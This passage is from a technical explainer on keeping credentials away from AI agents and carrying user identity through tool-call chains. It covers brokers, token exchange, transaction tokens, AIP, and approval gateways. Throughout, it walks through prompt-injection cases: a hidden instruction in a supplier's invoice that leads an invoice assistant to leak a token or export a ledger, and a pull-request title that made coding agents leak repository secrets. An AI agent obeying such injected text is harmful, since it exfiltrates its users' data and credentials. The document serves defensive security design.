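A similar case became public in April 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Context.ai, which makes an AI tool for office work, had blocked an intruder from its AWS environment in March. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) reports that Context.ai later concluded that the intruder had probably also compromised some users' OAuth tokens and had apparently used one to enter the Google Workspace of another company, Vercel. If the intruder used that token after the block, a 15-minute token lifetime would have prevented the second break-in.

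### Can the platform vouch for the agent?

Secretless authentication depends on evidence from the platform, which is strongest when a company runs its own agents on its own servers. Even then, an administrator can write careless selectors. If the only selector for the invoice assistant is the user account it runs under, every program under that account can obtain its identity. Someone who takes over the machine's operating system can also defeat the checks, because the SPIRE agent relies on the operating system to identify the calling process. Podala Narasimha therefore lists the operating system's core, the Kubernetes control software and the identity provider among the components a company has to trust.

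Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, proposes hardware protection for agents on compromised machines. The agent's policy checks would run in an enclave, an area of memory that the rest of the machine cannot read, and each action's token would be tied to a measurement of the code in that enclave. An attacker who controlled the machine could copy the token but not use it outside the enclave. Checking an enclave remotely takes 200 milliseconds or more, so Sharma would do it periodically, for example every 60 seconds, and reuse the result between checks. Sharma has not yet tested the design's speed on real hardware.

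An agent is harder to authenticate on a laptop than on a server. If Dana runs the assistant on her own machine, a security chip may be able to identify the laptop, but identifying the program is difficult because most of her programs run under the same user account. If the assistant is a Python script, the operating system may report only that Python is running. In practice, an agent on a laptop often signs in through the browser and keeps a refresh token so that Dana doesn't have to log in every morning. That token is a stored secret. Kasselman and colleagues suggest hardware-backed storage for private keys. Malware on the laptop could still use such a key but couldn't easily copy it. A key that stays there for years doesn't meet the strict definition of secretless, but it offers much of the benefit.

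Suppose instead that Dana's employer rents the assistant from a vendor, which runs it in its own cloud. The employer's SPIRE server cannot inspect the vendor's machines. SPIFFE handles this through federation, in which the two companies exchange trust bundles and the invoice system accepts SVIDs that the vendor's server has signed. The vendor would no longer need to keep a token for each customer the way Drift did, but the employer has to trust the vendor to attest its software properly. The vendor also needs a separate identifier for each customer, because if all its assistants share one, the invoice system can't detect an assistant working for the wrong company. Avirneni's pattern for shared build systems, which includes the team's name in the identifier, would help. Some older services don't accept SPIFFE and would need custom software to translate.

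Several agents may also share one container, in which case the platform identifies them as a single workload. In Red Hat's demonstration, the agent service holds the SVID, while agents such as `summarizer-hr` and `summarizer-tech` are mostly names in signed tokens. As Red Hat argues, a compromised service couldn't forge these tokens, because a separate login server signs them. But the service could presumably misuse any genuine token that passed through it, including one meant for a different agent.

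Podala Narasimha's rule of one service account per agent avoids this but requires running more containers. Red Hat's tools can give an agent its own SPIFFE identity when a company deploys it separately. However, Red Hat deploys the same container image several times under different names, so a selector that checks only the image would match both the HR summariser and the technical one.

### Is the issuer safer than the secrets it replaces?

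Anyone who steals a SPIRE server's signing key can create a valid identity for any workload in the trust domain, whereas a stolen API key usually gives access to one service. Secretless authentication therefore replaces many small risks with one large one, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how well the company guards the server.

As a rough calculation, suppose a company has *n* stored keys, each with a probability *p* of leaking in a given year and a cost *v* if it does. The expected loss is *npv*. If the issuer's key has a probability *q* of leaking, and a leak exposes everything the separate keys protected, the expected loss is *qnv*. The issuer has the lower expected loss whenever *q* is smaller than *p*, that is, whenever its key is safer than a typical stored key. This seems easy to achieve, given how often stored keys end up in logs and support cases. But the loss would come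 all at once, and some companies may accept a higher average cost to avoid that. They can use several trust domains, so that a stolen key for the finance domain can't create identities for payroll.

The issuer also has to keep running. With one-hour SVIDs that SPIRE renews halfway through, each workload has between 30 and 60 minutes left when an outage begins, so the first workloads lose their identities after half an hour. With 15-minute SVIDs, this would start after seven and a half minutes. A company that shortens lifetimes to limit theft therefore has less time to repair its issuer. Avirneni similarly warns that a compromised or misconfigured credential broker is a single point of failure for access control.

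### When the genuine agent makes the wrong call

Attestation establishes that the right software is running in the right place, but it doesn't guarantee that the software will behave properly, even in build pipelines. Avirneni writes that, with SPIFFE, compromised build machines can no longer impersonate privileged identities. This holds for the identities of other workloads, but if the compromised job itself has permission to release software, the attacker already has a privileged identity.

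Sharma describes an AI agent acting for a physician that has valid credentials but takes an action that a rule forbade a few seconds earlier. Podala Narasimha goes further and assumes that an attacker controls every tool the agent calls and every argument it supplies. Protection then has to come from limits outside the agent, such as a Kubernetes rule that stops any agent from deleting running software, even one with a genuine token. The preprint analyses attacks in theory and doesn't measure how often its controls would stop them.

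SPIRE's checks can't detect the injected line in the supplier's invoice. According to the *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts both projects, SPIFFE verifies the infrastructure a workload runs on and how the workload got there. Reading the invoice changes neither, so SPIRE still renews the assistant's SVID on schedule.

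## Keeping credentials away from the language model

"Secretless" also has a looser meaning, in which a secret exists but the language model never sees it. An agent can be secretless in one sense and not the other. The invoice assistant could receive a new SVID every hour and still copy a token into the text it sends to the model. Or the company could add a five-year-old API key to the assistant's requests at a point the model can't access. The assistant would then rely on a stored secret, so it wouldn't be secretless in the strict sense, but no injected instruction could make the model repeat the key.

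### Why short-lived tokens need hiding too

A model's context is all the text it receives with a request, including instructions, earlier messages and tool results. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces how an API key pasted into a chat is copied into the conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. Most of these systems are designed to store and retrieve text, which makes them unsuitable for secrets. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns that personal data can leak from agents by similar routes.

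A short lifetime makes many of these copies harmless, but it protects much less against prompt injection. Suppose the assistant's context contains a 15-minute token, and the supplier's invoice hides an instruction to open a web address with the token appended. When the assistant opens the address, the supplier's server receives the token, and a script can use it immediately. The thieves in the Drift case exported Cloudflare's support cases in less than three and a half minutes.

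*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a similar theft from 2026. An attacker hid instructions in the title of a pull request, which is a proposed change to a code repository. Several coding agents running in build pipelines followed the instructions and leaked the repository's secrets through the code-hosting site. The agents could read the secrets because they were in the agents' own environment.

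### The rule in the IETF draft

Kasselman and colleagues write in the July 2026 version of their draft that the language model must not have access to the agent's credentials, or to any others that tools and services may require. Their June version had no such rule in its section on issuing credentials. Yaron Sheffer asked for it in a review two days later, arguing that the model is the part of an agent most vulnerable to prompt injection. The IETF's WIMSE working group has since adopted the draft under a new name, but it remains a work in progress.

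The rule restricts only the model, so the agent program may hold a token and attach it after the model has chosen a tool. MCP clients already work this way on the web.

This protection is weak if the agent also runs commands that the model writes. A single command can print all the program's environment variables, and the output returns to the model as a tool result. In a reply to Sheffer, Bu (2026) suggests moving tokens, keys and signing into a separate component. That component would receive a limited request from the model's side and could refuse it.

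### A broker adds the key

A credential broker can be that component. Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, an individual Internet-Draft that was due to expire in September, describes a version called a proxy gateway. For Dana's payment, it would work like this:

1. The model names the tool `draft_payment` and supplies the invoice number and amount.
2. The agent program sends the request to the broker, along with a session token that identifies the agent.
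3. The broker checks the session token and the company's policy.
4. The broker adds the invoice system's real API key and forwards the request.
5. The invoice system replies to the broker, which passes the reply to the agent.

The invoice system needs no changes because it receives an ordinary request with an ordinary key. However, every call takes an extra network hop, and the company needs a broker that can handle each service's format. If a service repeats the key in an error message, the broker also has to remove it before the reply reaches the model.

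Hartman recommends the proxy mainly for high-security settings and for services that can't issue short-lived tokens. In other cases, the broker would give the agent a short-lived token, as in Avirneni's design. Giving the agent a token avoids the bottleneck but puts a working credential in the agent's memory, so the agent complies with the IETF rule only if the model can't read that memory.

Companies already use brokers of this kind. *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained*, a blog post by the vendor Infisical, lists Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain among those that add credentials outside the agent. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security design for healthcare agents that puts the broker in a second container beside each agent. *Turn* (2026) builds the idea into a programming language. Programs in the language handle only the name of a service, and its runtime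 loads the token when it sends the request.

Kenney and colleagues tested the vault made by their employer, Corvic AI, in September 2026. They ran 16 probes from code inside the agent's sandbox, and all 16 had the expected result. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code supplied no credential. The code found no key in its environment variables or in 12 common file locations, and three websites that repeat back whatever they receive showed no sign of one. One connection to another service failed because the vault sent the key in a header when the service required it as a query parameter. That mistake exposed nothing, but it shows that somebody still has to configure the vault correctly for each service.

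These results suggest that the vault hides keys as designed under ordinary conditions. Kenney and colleagues did not test redirects or a hostile destination, and they say the most valuable next test would be a standard prompt-injection benchmark.

### A password manager fills in the login page

A broker is little use when the agent has to log in to a website the way a person would. 1Password, a password manager, released an integration for this with Anthropic's assistant Claude on 16 July 2026, initially for Mac. Cohen and Culea (2026), in *1Password for Claude*, give the example of a business owner who asks Claude for a revenue summary from the payment service Stripe. If Dana's invoice system had a login page, the process would run as follows, according to 1Password's security documentation:

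1. **Pairing.** 1Password checks the Claude app's code signature and asks Dana to confirm the connection. She does this once per account.
2. **Request.** Claude asks for a login to the invoice site and may add a short reason. 1Password uses the request only to search for matching logins and shows it to Dana as plain text.
3. **Approval.** Dana approves the suggested login, chooses another or refuses. Anthropic's help page adds that she confirms her choice with biometrics, such as a fingerprint.
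4. **Filling.** Claude stops reading the page. 1Password fills in the password and any one-time code, submits the form and checks that the submission went through. If it fails, 1Password clears the fields before Claude looks again.
5. **Expiry.** 1Password discards its temporary copy when the task ends or the browser closes, and after nine hours at most.

1Password fills a login only into a page that matches the website saved with that login, so a fake login page on the supplier's site would not receive it. While Claude controls a browser tab, 1Password also removes its buttons from the page, which prevents Claude from clicking through to other logins.

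1Password's guarantees end once the login is complete. The website then usually keeps the browser signed in with a cookie, which is in effect a bearer token. The security documentation explains the design but reports no tests of it against attacks.

### A hardware key signs under a mandate

A passkey replaces a password with a pair of keys. The private key often stays in secure hardware, and the browser lets it sign only for the website it belongs to. An unattended agent can't use a passkey because each use requires a human gesture, such as a fingerprint. Ganesan's *Agent Authenticator* is a proposal for an equivalent that agents can use. It is a separate program on the agent's machine, and it would handle Dana's payment in five steps:

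1. **Registration.** The authenticator creates a key pair for the invoice system alone. The private key stays in the machine's security chip, which supplies evidence of this to the invoice system.
2. **Mandate.** Dana reads a plain-language statement of what the assistant may do and signs it with her own passkey. The mandate lists the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date.
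3. **Request.** The model asks to draft the payment. The software that launched the agent reads the service's address from the live connection, so the model can't substitute another.
4. **Check.** The authenticator compares the action with the mandate. If the action needs fresh approval, it sends a summary to Dana's phone and waits for her signature.
5. **Signature.** The authenticator signs the request. The invoice system verifies the signature, the mandate and any approval, then issues a short-lived token that works only with the same key.

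Ganesan's stated goal is to keep any credential that can obtain new tokens out of the model's process. This is slightly weaker than the IETF rule because a short-lived token might still reach the process, although a thief couldn't use that token without the key.

Ganesan has not built a full implementation and reports no measurements. Ganesan predicts that the design would have blocked three of five real incidents and contained the other two, but this is one author's judgement based on the incident reports.

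### Compromised machines and old services

The three designs differ most in what an attacker gains by taking over the agent's machine and in whether they work with services that accept only API keys.

| Design | Who holds the secret | What the model sees | What an attacker on the agent's machine can do | Services that accept only API keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker | The broker's vault | Tool names and replies | Send requests through the broker, and possibly read its keys if it runs on the same machine | Yes |
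| 1Password for Claude | The user's vault, with a temporary copy in the browser extension | The login's title, username and websites, and whether the fill succeeded | Interfere with the protections | No, website logins only |
| Agent Authenticator | The machine's secure hardware | Replies, and perhaps a short-lived token | Ask for signatures, but not copy the keys | Only through a broker, with a lower assurance rating |

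Support for old services matters a great deal at present. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. For servers that use static keys, the Agent Authenticator would have to get the old kind of token through a broker, and would lose its main advantage, a key that nobody can copy.

The authenticator tries to avoid signing for malware by serving only processes it launched itself. On a laptop, it has the same difficulty telling one program from another, and Ganesan concedes that an attacker with administrator rights could defeat the check.

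When a company uses a credential broker, the broker's own machine is the most damaging one for an attacker to compromise. In March 2026, attackers put credential-stealing code into published packages of LiteLLM, a gateway that holds companies' API keys for many AI providers. Hartman presents this as a reason to adopt a credential broker, but LiteLLM was already doing a similar job, so the case also shows how much an attacker can gain from compromising one. To limit this risk, Hartman divides the broker into two parts. One makes decisions and never touches credentials, and the other only delivers them. An attacker who took over the first part would get no keys, but could still approve harmful requests.

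Password managers are attractive targets for the same reason. MacRumors (2026) reported a security breach at 1Password on 25 November. Because 1Password encrypts its customers' vaults, a breach at the company need not expose their passwords.

### Misusing a key without seeing it

The main objection to all these designs is that an attacker may not need the key. If Dana asks for a summary and the hidden line in the supplier's invoice leads the model to choose `export_invoices`, the broker adds the real key and returns the entire ledger.

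Kenney and colleagues acknowledge this about their own vault. They score each threat from 1 to 25 by their own judgement. With the vault in place, the score for a secret pasted into a prompt falls from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions falls only from 20 to 15. Even that reduction seems too large, since the vault doesn't change the permissions.

Hiding the key still limits the damage, because the supplier can't use it from another computer a week later and every misuse has to pass through a broker that can log it and cut it off. The agent also has to make a second call to send the ledger outside the company. The broker in *Caging the Agents* allows only listed destinations and limits the size of each request. These rules would block an upload to the supplier's server, but if the company's email service is on the list, the agent could send the ledger as an attachment.

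The broker could ask the agent to justify the export. Hartman's design includes such a justification, but only as evidence for the log, not as permission. This is sensible because the model has also read the supplier's invoice, which could have influenced the justification.

1Password asks Dana for approval before Claude reads the invoice, so her approval can't guard against the hidden line. The request to sign in to the invoice site is accurate, and she approves it because she wants the summary. Claude then opens the invoice while the site's export button is one click away. 1Password lists this among its accepted risks and leaves the agent's behaviour after login to the agent product's own safeguards.

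In theory, the Agent Authenticator has the best defence. A key for the invoice system can't sign requests to Dana's bank, and the agent has no key for the supplier's server. If the mandate covers reading invoices and drafting payments but not exports, the authenticator won't sign an export request. If Dana sometimes needs exports, the mandate can require her approval for each one. If she had asked for a summary, seeing an export request on her phone would give her a good reason to refuse.

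Her approval is a signature on that one action, and the invoice system can verify it. A click on "allow" in the agent's own window gives the invoice system no proof that she approved the action, and Kasselman and colleagues don't accept such a click as sufficient authorisation. The invoice system must also limit the token it issues to the approved action, or the agent could use it for something else.

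An attack that stays within the mandate would still succeed. If the hidden line contains an instruction to draft a payment on the supplier's inflated second bill, the mandate allows it because drafting payments is one of the assistant's jobs. Dana could sign a mandate that names only invoice 4471, but then she would need a new one for every task. She could also require approval for every draft, but that would bring back the stream of prompts that people learn to accept without reading. Ganesan limits prompts to the actions listed in the mandate, but leaves it to future user studies to test whether people would review the prompts carefully.

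## Carrying the user's identity and context through a chain of tool calls

A credential broker that adds the company's API key to each request hides the key from the language model, but it can also hide Dana's identity from the invoice system. If the invoice system receives only the company's key, it can't distinguish a task Dana started from one started by a colleague or a scheduled job. The problem gets worse when the invoice system has to call a payment service to finish the job, because that service also needs information about whose authority it is acting on and which software is using that authority.

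### Acting as Dana or acting for Dana

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, 2020) distinguishes two ways an agent can use Dana's authority, impersonation and delegation. An agent that impersonates Dana is indistinguishable from her wherever its token works, although the issuer can still limit the token's scope and lifetime. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, so the service can identify both Dana and the agent representing her.

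Agents commonly impersonate their users. South gives the example of agents that operate websites through a browser, which outside services cannot tell apart from their users. When 1Password fills in Dana's password for Claude, the website receives what looks like an ordinary login by Dana. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, argues that developers who use unmodified OAuth for agents end up either replaying the user's token or using broad static keys.

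With delegation, the invoice system can apply stricter rules to the agent than to Dana, and her employer can block the agent without locking her out. A delegated token usually identifies Dana in its `sub` (subject) claim and the agent in its `act` (actor) claim. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent in `client_id` instead, so a service that accepts both kinds of token has to read the agent's identity from a different claim for each.

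### Why the agent shouldn't forward Dana's token

The easiest way to carry Dana's identity down the chain is to forward her token. The agent sends it to the invoice system, which sends it to the payment service. This works only if each service accepts tokens addressed to other services, so anyone who steals the token from the least secure service can use it at all the others.

Forwarding the token also gives each service more access than it needs. The payment service only has to draft one payment, but it would receive a token that can also read and export invoices. Its log would contain the same token whether the call came from the agent, the invoice system or a thief.

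Proof of possession rules out forwarding altogether, because the invoice system doesn't have the agent's private key. It needs a token of its own.

### Three hops and three tokens

Token exchange provides one. A program sends the authorisation server the token it received and asks for a different token in return. Suppose Dana opens the invoice assistant from her company's internal portal and asks for the draft payment of 1,240 euros for invoice 4471:

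1. **Portal to assistant.** At 9:00 the authorisation server issues token 1, which is addressed to the assistant and lasts an hour.
2. **Assistant to invoice system.** At 9:05 the assistant sends the authorisation server token 1 as the `subject_token` and its own JWT-SVID as the `actor_token`. It names the invoice system as the audience and lists the scopes it wants. The server checks both tokens and issues token 2.
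3. **Invoice system to payment service.** At 9:06 the invoice system sends token 2 and proof of its own identity, and receives token 3 for the payment service.

| Claim | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Dana | Dana | Dana |
| Actor | None | Invoice assistant | Invoice system, with the assistant nested inside |
| Audience | Invoice assistant | Invoice system | Payment service |
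| Scope | `invoices:read` `invoices:export` `payments:write` | `invoices:read` `payments:write` | `payments:write` |
| Expiry | 10:00 | 9:15 | 9:07 |
| Removed by the exchange | | Bulk export and 45 minutes | Reading invoices and 8 minutes |

Decoded, token 3 looks like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "dana@example.com",
  "aud": "https://payments.example.com",
  "scope": "payments:write",
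  "exp": 1789981620,
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://invoices.example.com",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-assistant"
    }
  }
}
```

Jones notes that if a program sends a `subject_token` without an `actor_token`, delegation is impossible and the result is impersonation. Even when the program sends both, the authorisation server decides whether to name both parties in the new token.

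The server should also authenticate the program making the request, because otherwise anyone who steals token 1 can trade it for other tokens. Token 1 can include a `may_act` claim that names the assistant as the only program allowed to act for Dana, so the server can refuse requests from any other program.

The exchanges protect Dana from the later services more than from the assistant. An exchange normally leaves the old token valid, so the assistant still has token 1, with its export permission, until 10:00. If the hidden line in the supplier's invoice leads the model to choose an export, the assistant can ask the authorisation server for a token to do it. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on delegation between agents, similarly argues that token exchange records each hop but that no part of the infrastructure computes and enforces a narrower scope at each one. The scopes in the table shrink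 because the programs asked for less, or because someone wrote a policy that required it.

Revocation has a similar gap, because an exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the company revokes token 1 at 9:06, token 2 still works until 9:15. Just before 9:15, the invoice system could exchange token 2 for another one-minute payment token, which would work until almost 9:16. A company can build a system that passes revocations down the chain, but the standard doesn't provide one.

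### Which actors the payment service may consider

Suppose the company wants to block automatic payments above 500 euros if an AI agent appears anywhere in the chain. Token 3 lists the assistant in its inner `act` claim, but the standard forbids the payment service from using that information to decide access. The service must consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor, here the invoice system, and treat earlier actors as "informational only".

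The company can still enforce its rule one step earlier, when the invoice system exchanges token 2 for token 3. The assistant is the current actor in token 2, so the authorisation server can take the assistant into account and either refuse the exchange or add a 500-euro limit to token 3 as a top-level claim. In a longer chain, the server would have to copy that limit into every later token.

Two individual Internet-Drafts would make the chain more useful. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve and validate the chain across exchanges, including some that reveal only part of it. Partial disclosure helps privacy, because every recipient of a full chain can see which internal systems handled the request. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format for actors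 across several kinds of token, including a way to mark each actor's entity type.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), another proposal, replaces the nested claims with a list of steps. Each step records who delegated to whom, when, with what scope and under which issuer. The receiving service must check that the steps are in order, that the recipient of each step is the delegator in the next, and that no step widens the scope. It must also evaluate the whole chain against its own policy, which would make the 500-euro rule possible. However, the proposal doesn't require each step to be signed, and without those signatures the service has to trust whoever assembled the list.

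### A token for one transaction

Token 3 allows the invoice system to draft payments, but it doesn't contain the invoice number or the amount. A transaction token can include both. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a short-lived signed token that accompanies one request through all the services inside a trust domain, a group of systems under common security controls.

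Suppose the company's finance systems form such a domain, with a gateway at the entrance. The gateway receives the assistant's call with token 2 and sends the details to a transaction token service, which returns something like this:

```json
{
  "aud": "finance.example.com",
  "iat": 1789981560,
  "exp": 1789981620,
  "txn": "b81f-20c7",
  "sub": "dana@example.com",
  "req_wl": "gateway.finance.example.com",
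  "scope": "payments:draft",
  "rctx": { "req_ip": "192.0.2.17" },
  "tctx": {
    "action": "draft_payment",
    "invoice_id": "4471",
    "amount_eur": 1240
  }
}
```

The `txn` claim identifies the transaction, and `req_wl` identifies the workload that requested the token. The request context, `rctx`, describes the circumstances of the call, such as the network address it came from. The transaction context, `tctx`, contains the details that must stay the same throughout the chain. The token's scope may be narrower than token 2's but never wider. Each service checks the token and passes it on unchanged, so in this design the payment service receives the transaction token instead of token 3.

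If the invoice system has a bug, or an attacker controls it, the amount could change from 1,240 to 12,400 euros on the way to the payment service. If the amount changes inside the token, the signature no longer matches and the payment service must reject the token. If it changes only in the request sent alongside the token, the token remains valid. The payment service then detects the change only if it compares the two amounts, and Tulshibagwale and colleagues let each service decide whether to do so.

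The third possibility is that the model got the amount wrong before the token was created. The gateway copies the amount from the assistant's call, not from Dana's sentence. If the model wrote 12,400 in that call, the token prevents the amount from being corrected later in the chain.

Someone who copies a transaction token can replay it until it expires, so these tokens should last minutes at most. A service can remember each `txn` value and reject repeats, but this is hard when several copies of the service don't share memory. It would also block a legitimate second call within the same transaction. A transaction token also doesn't prove which service is presenting it, so services still need SVIDs or something similar to authenticate each other.

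The core specification has no dedicated field for an agent. IETF's *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), an individual draft, adds an `actor` field for the agent and a `principal` field for the person or system that started it. The core specification is further along. In September 2026 it had the working group's consensus and was waiting for a write-up. The group aimed to submit it in December to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves IETF standards.

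### Signing the message itself

The payment service also needs to verify that the request it receives is the one the invoice system sent. Ordinary proof of possession shows that the sender has the right key but, depending on the method, may not cover the contents of the request. Kasselman and colleagues describe two methods that tie the proof to a particular message.

With HTTP Message Signatures, the invoice system signs parts of its web request, including the method, the path and a digest (a checksum) of the body. If anything between the two services changes 1,240 to 12,400 in the body, the digest no longer matches and the payment service can reject the request. The profile the IETF is developing for workloads requires this digest.

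The other method, the Workload Proof Token, is a signed token that the sender creates for each message. It contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique identifier and a hash of the sender's identity token. It can also contain a hash of a transaction token, which prevents an attacker from attaching a valid proof to a different transaction. But Kasselman and colleagues don't list a digest of the message body among its claims, so message signatures seem better for protecting a payment amount.

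Neither method can detect a dishonest sender. If the invoice system changes the amount and then signs the request, the signature is still valid. The payment service needs the transaction token to see the original amount, the message signature to confirm the current request, and its own rule for comparing the two.

### Crossing into another company

A transaction token works only inside its own trust domain. If the payment service belongs to a bank, the bank will have its own authorisation server and no reason to accept tokens from Dana's company. Tulshibagwale and colleagues recommend using identity chaining, another OAuth draft, in this case. The invoice system requests a signed grant from its own authorisation server, addressed to the bank's authorisation server, and presents it there. The bank's server checks the signature, applies the bank's rules and issues a token for the payment service.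 The two companies must already have agreed to trust each other's signatures and decided how to identify Dana.

Many companies already have part of that agreement, because their employees use one company login for outside services. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, build on this. Their draft, ID-JAG for short, is informally called Cross-App Access. For the assistant, it would work roughly as follows:

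1. Dana logs in to the assistant through her company's identity provider, which gives the assistant a signed statement that she has done so.
2. The assistant sends this statement back to the identity provider and asks for a grant addressed to the bank's authorisation server.
3. If the company's policy allows the connection, the identity provider issues the grant.
4. The assistant presents the grant to the bank's authorisation server, which already trusts that identity provider for logins, and receives an access token.

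The company can decide in one place which agents may connect to which outside services, and the assistant doesn't need a stored key for the bank. But the bank still decides what its token allows. The grant also starts from Dana's login, which is evidence that she was present that morning but not that she asked for this payment.

ID-JAG is still an IETF draft. Version 04, from May 2026, was a work item of the OAuth working group and had not yet gone to the IESG. Draft status does not indicate how widely companies use it. A connection works only if the assistant, the identity provider and the bank's authorisation server all support the grant, so adoption is likely to depend on whichever of the three adds support last.

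### Tokens that the holder can narrow

In all these designs, a program that wants a narrower token has to ask a server for it. Macaroons, which Google researchers and others introduced in 2014, let the holder narrow a token without asking a server. A macaroon is a bearer token with a list of restrictions, called caveats. Any holder can add to the list, but nobody can remove restrictions from it.

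This works because of a keyed checksum called an HMAC, which nobody can compute without the key. Suppose the invoice system has a secret key *K* and issues a token with the identifier *id*. The assistant then adds two caveats:

- *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*)
- *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "invoice = 4471")
- *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "action = read")

Each checksum is the key for the next one. The assistant gives a sub-agent the identifier, the two caveats and *s*₂, but keeps *s*₀ and *s*₁. The sub-agent can add a third caveat by computing *s*₃. To remove "action = read", it would need *s*₁, which it can't compute from *s*₂. The invoice system has *K*, so it can recompute the sequence and check that the last value matches.

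Any service that can check a macaroon can also create one, because both require *K*. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes the Agent Identity Protocol, which avoids this weakness by using public-key signatures and has working code in Python and Rust. For calls with several hops, the protocol uses Biscuit, an existing token format in which each party adds a signed block.

If Dana's company used AIP, the company's system would sign the first block, which might allow reading invoices and drafting payments for 30 minutes, with at most three delegations. When the assistant starts a sub-agent to read attachments, it adds a block that names the sub-agent, allows only reading and gives a reason. The sub-agent's public key is its identifier, so nobody has to register it in advance, and the assistant could use the improvised sub-agents that Agentic JWT rules out. The invoice system checks every signature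 and refuses the call if any block allows more than the one before it. At the end, the sub-agent can add a block reporting what it did and what it cost, although by default this is only its own account.

AIP tokens can also include a spending limit, but the limit applies to each token separately and the token doesn't keep a running total. An agent with a limit of 500 cents could give ten sub-agents 100 cents each, and every token would pass. Prakash leaves tracking the total to the software that runs the agents.

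### What the AIP tests measured

The protocol is fast. On one laptop, checking a token with five delegations took 0.745 milliseconds in Rust, and the token was about 2.4 kilobytes. In ten runs where one agent delegated a task to another, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds to an average of 2,749. Prakash ran everything on a single machine, so the tests don't include delays between data centres.

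AIP rejected all 600 attack attempts in the security test, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Prakash ran six attacks 100 times each, and most of the checks give the same answer every time, so the repetitions add little. Ordinary signed tokens also stopped four of the six attacks. The other two, delegating beyond the permitted depth and delegating without a stated reason, break rules that ordinary tokens don't have. AIP would have accepted any non-empty reason. The test shows that the code enforces its own rules, and Prakash leaves a comparison with a full OAuth system for later.

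Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* reports that the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers on the public internet and checked 119 of them by hand. All 119 listed their tools without asking for a login. Prakash's case for AIP begins with this study, but overstates it as a scan of about 2,000 servers that found none with authentication. If the 119 were a random sample, up to about 2.5% of the servers, or some 46 of the 1,862, could still require authentication. A server that lists its tools without a login might still require one to run them, and servers that reveal less are probably harder for a scan to find.

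Bitsight, another security company, counted roughly 1,000 exposed MCP servers without authorisation controls (SiliconANGLE, 2025). But Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* points out that developers generally mean these servers to run locally or on a trusted network. The scans found only exposed servers, so they are a poor guide to MCP servers in general. Still, a server that requires no credentials won't check a delegation chain either, however well the token is designed.

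### Offline narrowing or central exchange

A company that wants narrower tokens at each hop has to choose between asking a server every time and letting agents narrow their own.

| | Central exchange | Offline narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation | The server can refuse the next exchange, but existing tokens may work until they expire | Tokens work until they expire unless every service checks a revocation list |
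| Latency | One network request per exchange | Local computation, under a millisecond in Prakash's tests |
| Audit | The server can log every exchange as it happens | The token contains the signed chain, but nobody has a central record unless the services send one |
| If the server is down | No new tokens | Agents can still delegate |

Latency is the weakest reason to prefer offline narrowing. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, two would add 100 milliseconds, or less than 4%, to a task like the one Prakash timed, because the language model takes most of the time. The difference would matter more for an agent that makes hundreds of quick calls, though the agent can reuse a token until it expires.

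Availability is a better reason. *HDP* (2026) proposes recording a person's authorisation in one growing token. It stresses that services can verify the token offline, whereas token exchange needs a reachable server. This helps when agents work across companies that share no server.

Central exchange is clearly better for revocation. If Dana's employer discovers at 9:10 that the assistant is misbehaving, it can tell the authorisation server to refuse all further exchanges. With AIP, the assistant can keep creating sub-agents until its token expires, which can take most of an hour. AIP lets an agent's owner publish a revocation list, but neither version of Prakash's code enforces it.

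For payments inside one company, central exchange seems safer, since the company already runs an authorisation server and may need to stop an agent quickly. Offline narrowing suits short, low-risk tasks such as reading attachments. A company could also combine the two by issuing a five-minute token centrally and letting agents narrow it offline.

### Tying each call to Dana's last message

A delegation chain usually starts with a login or an approval, which may be hours old by the time the agent acts. *AIAUTHZ* (Kodathala, 2026) instead ties each tool call to the user's latest message. aiAuthZ is a gateway that runs on a separate machine from the agent.

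When Dana sends a message, her software signs it with a secret key she shares with the gateway. The signature covers her identity, the session, a hash of the message, the time and a single-use random number. The gateway verifies the signature and records the message as the session's active message. Every tool call must then include that message's identifier. The gateway looks up who sent the message, checks that person's role and the call's arguments against a policy, and allows or refuses the call.

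This works well against people who pretend to be Dana. A supplier who writes to the agent claiming that she has approved a payment can't produce her signature, so the claim has no effect on the gateway. It doesn't help against the hidden line in the invoice. Dana did ask for a summary, so her message is the active one, and the export that follows counts as hers. Kodathala acknowledges that only the policy on her role and the call's arguments can limit such an attack.

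Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios, based on a published study of failures in live agents. Each model tried each scenario five times, and a single dangerous call counted as a failure. One model refused all eight attacks, while the weakest of the fully tested models refused only three. No attack succeeded with the gateway in place, but Kodathala acknowledges that this result was close to guaranteed because the policy barred the attacker's assigned role from using the dangerous tools.

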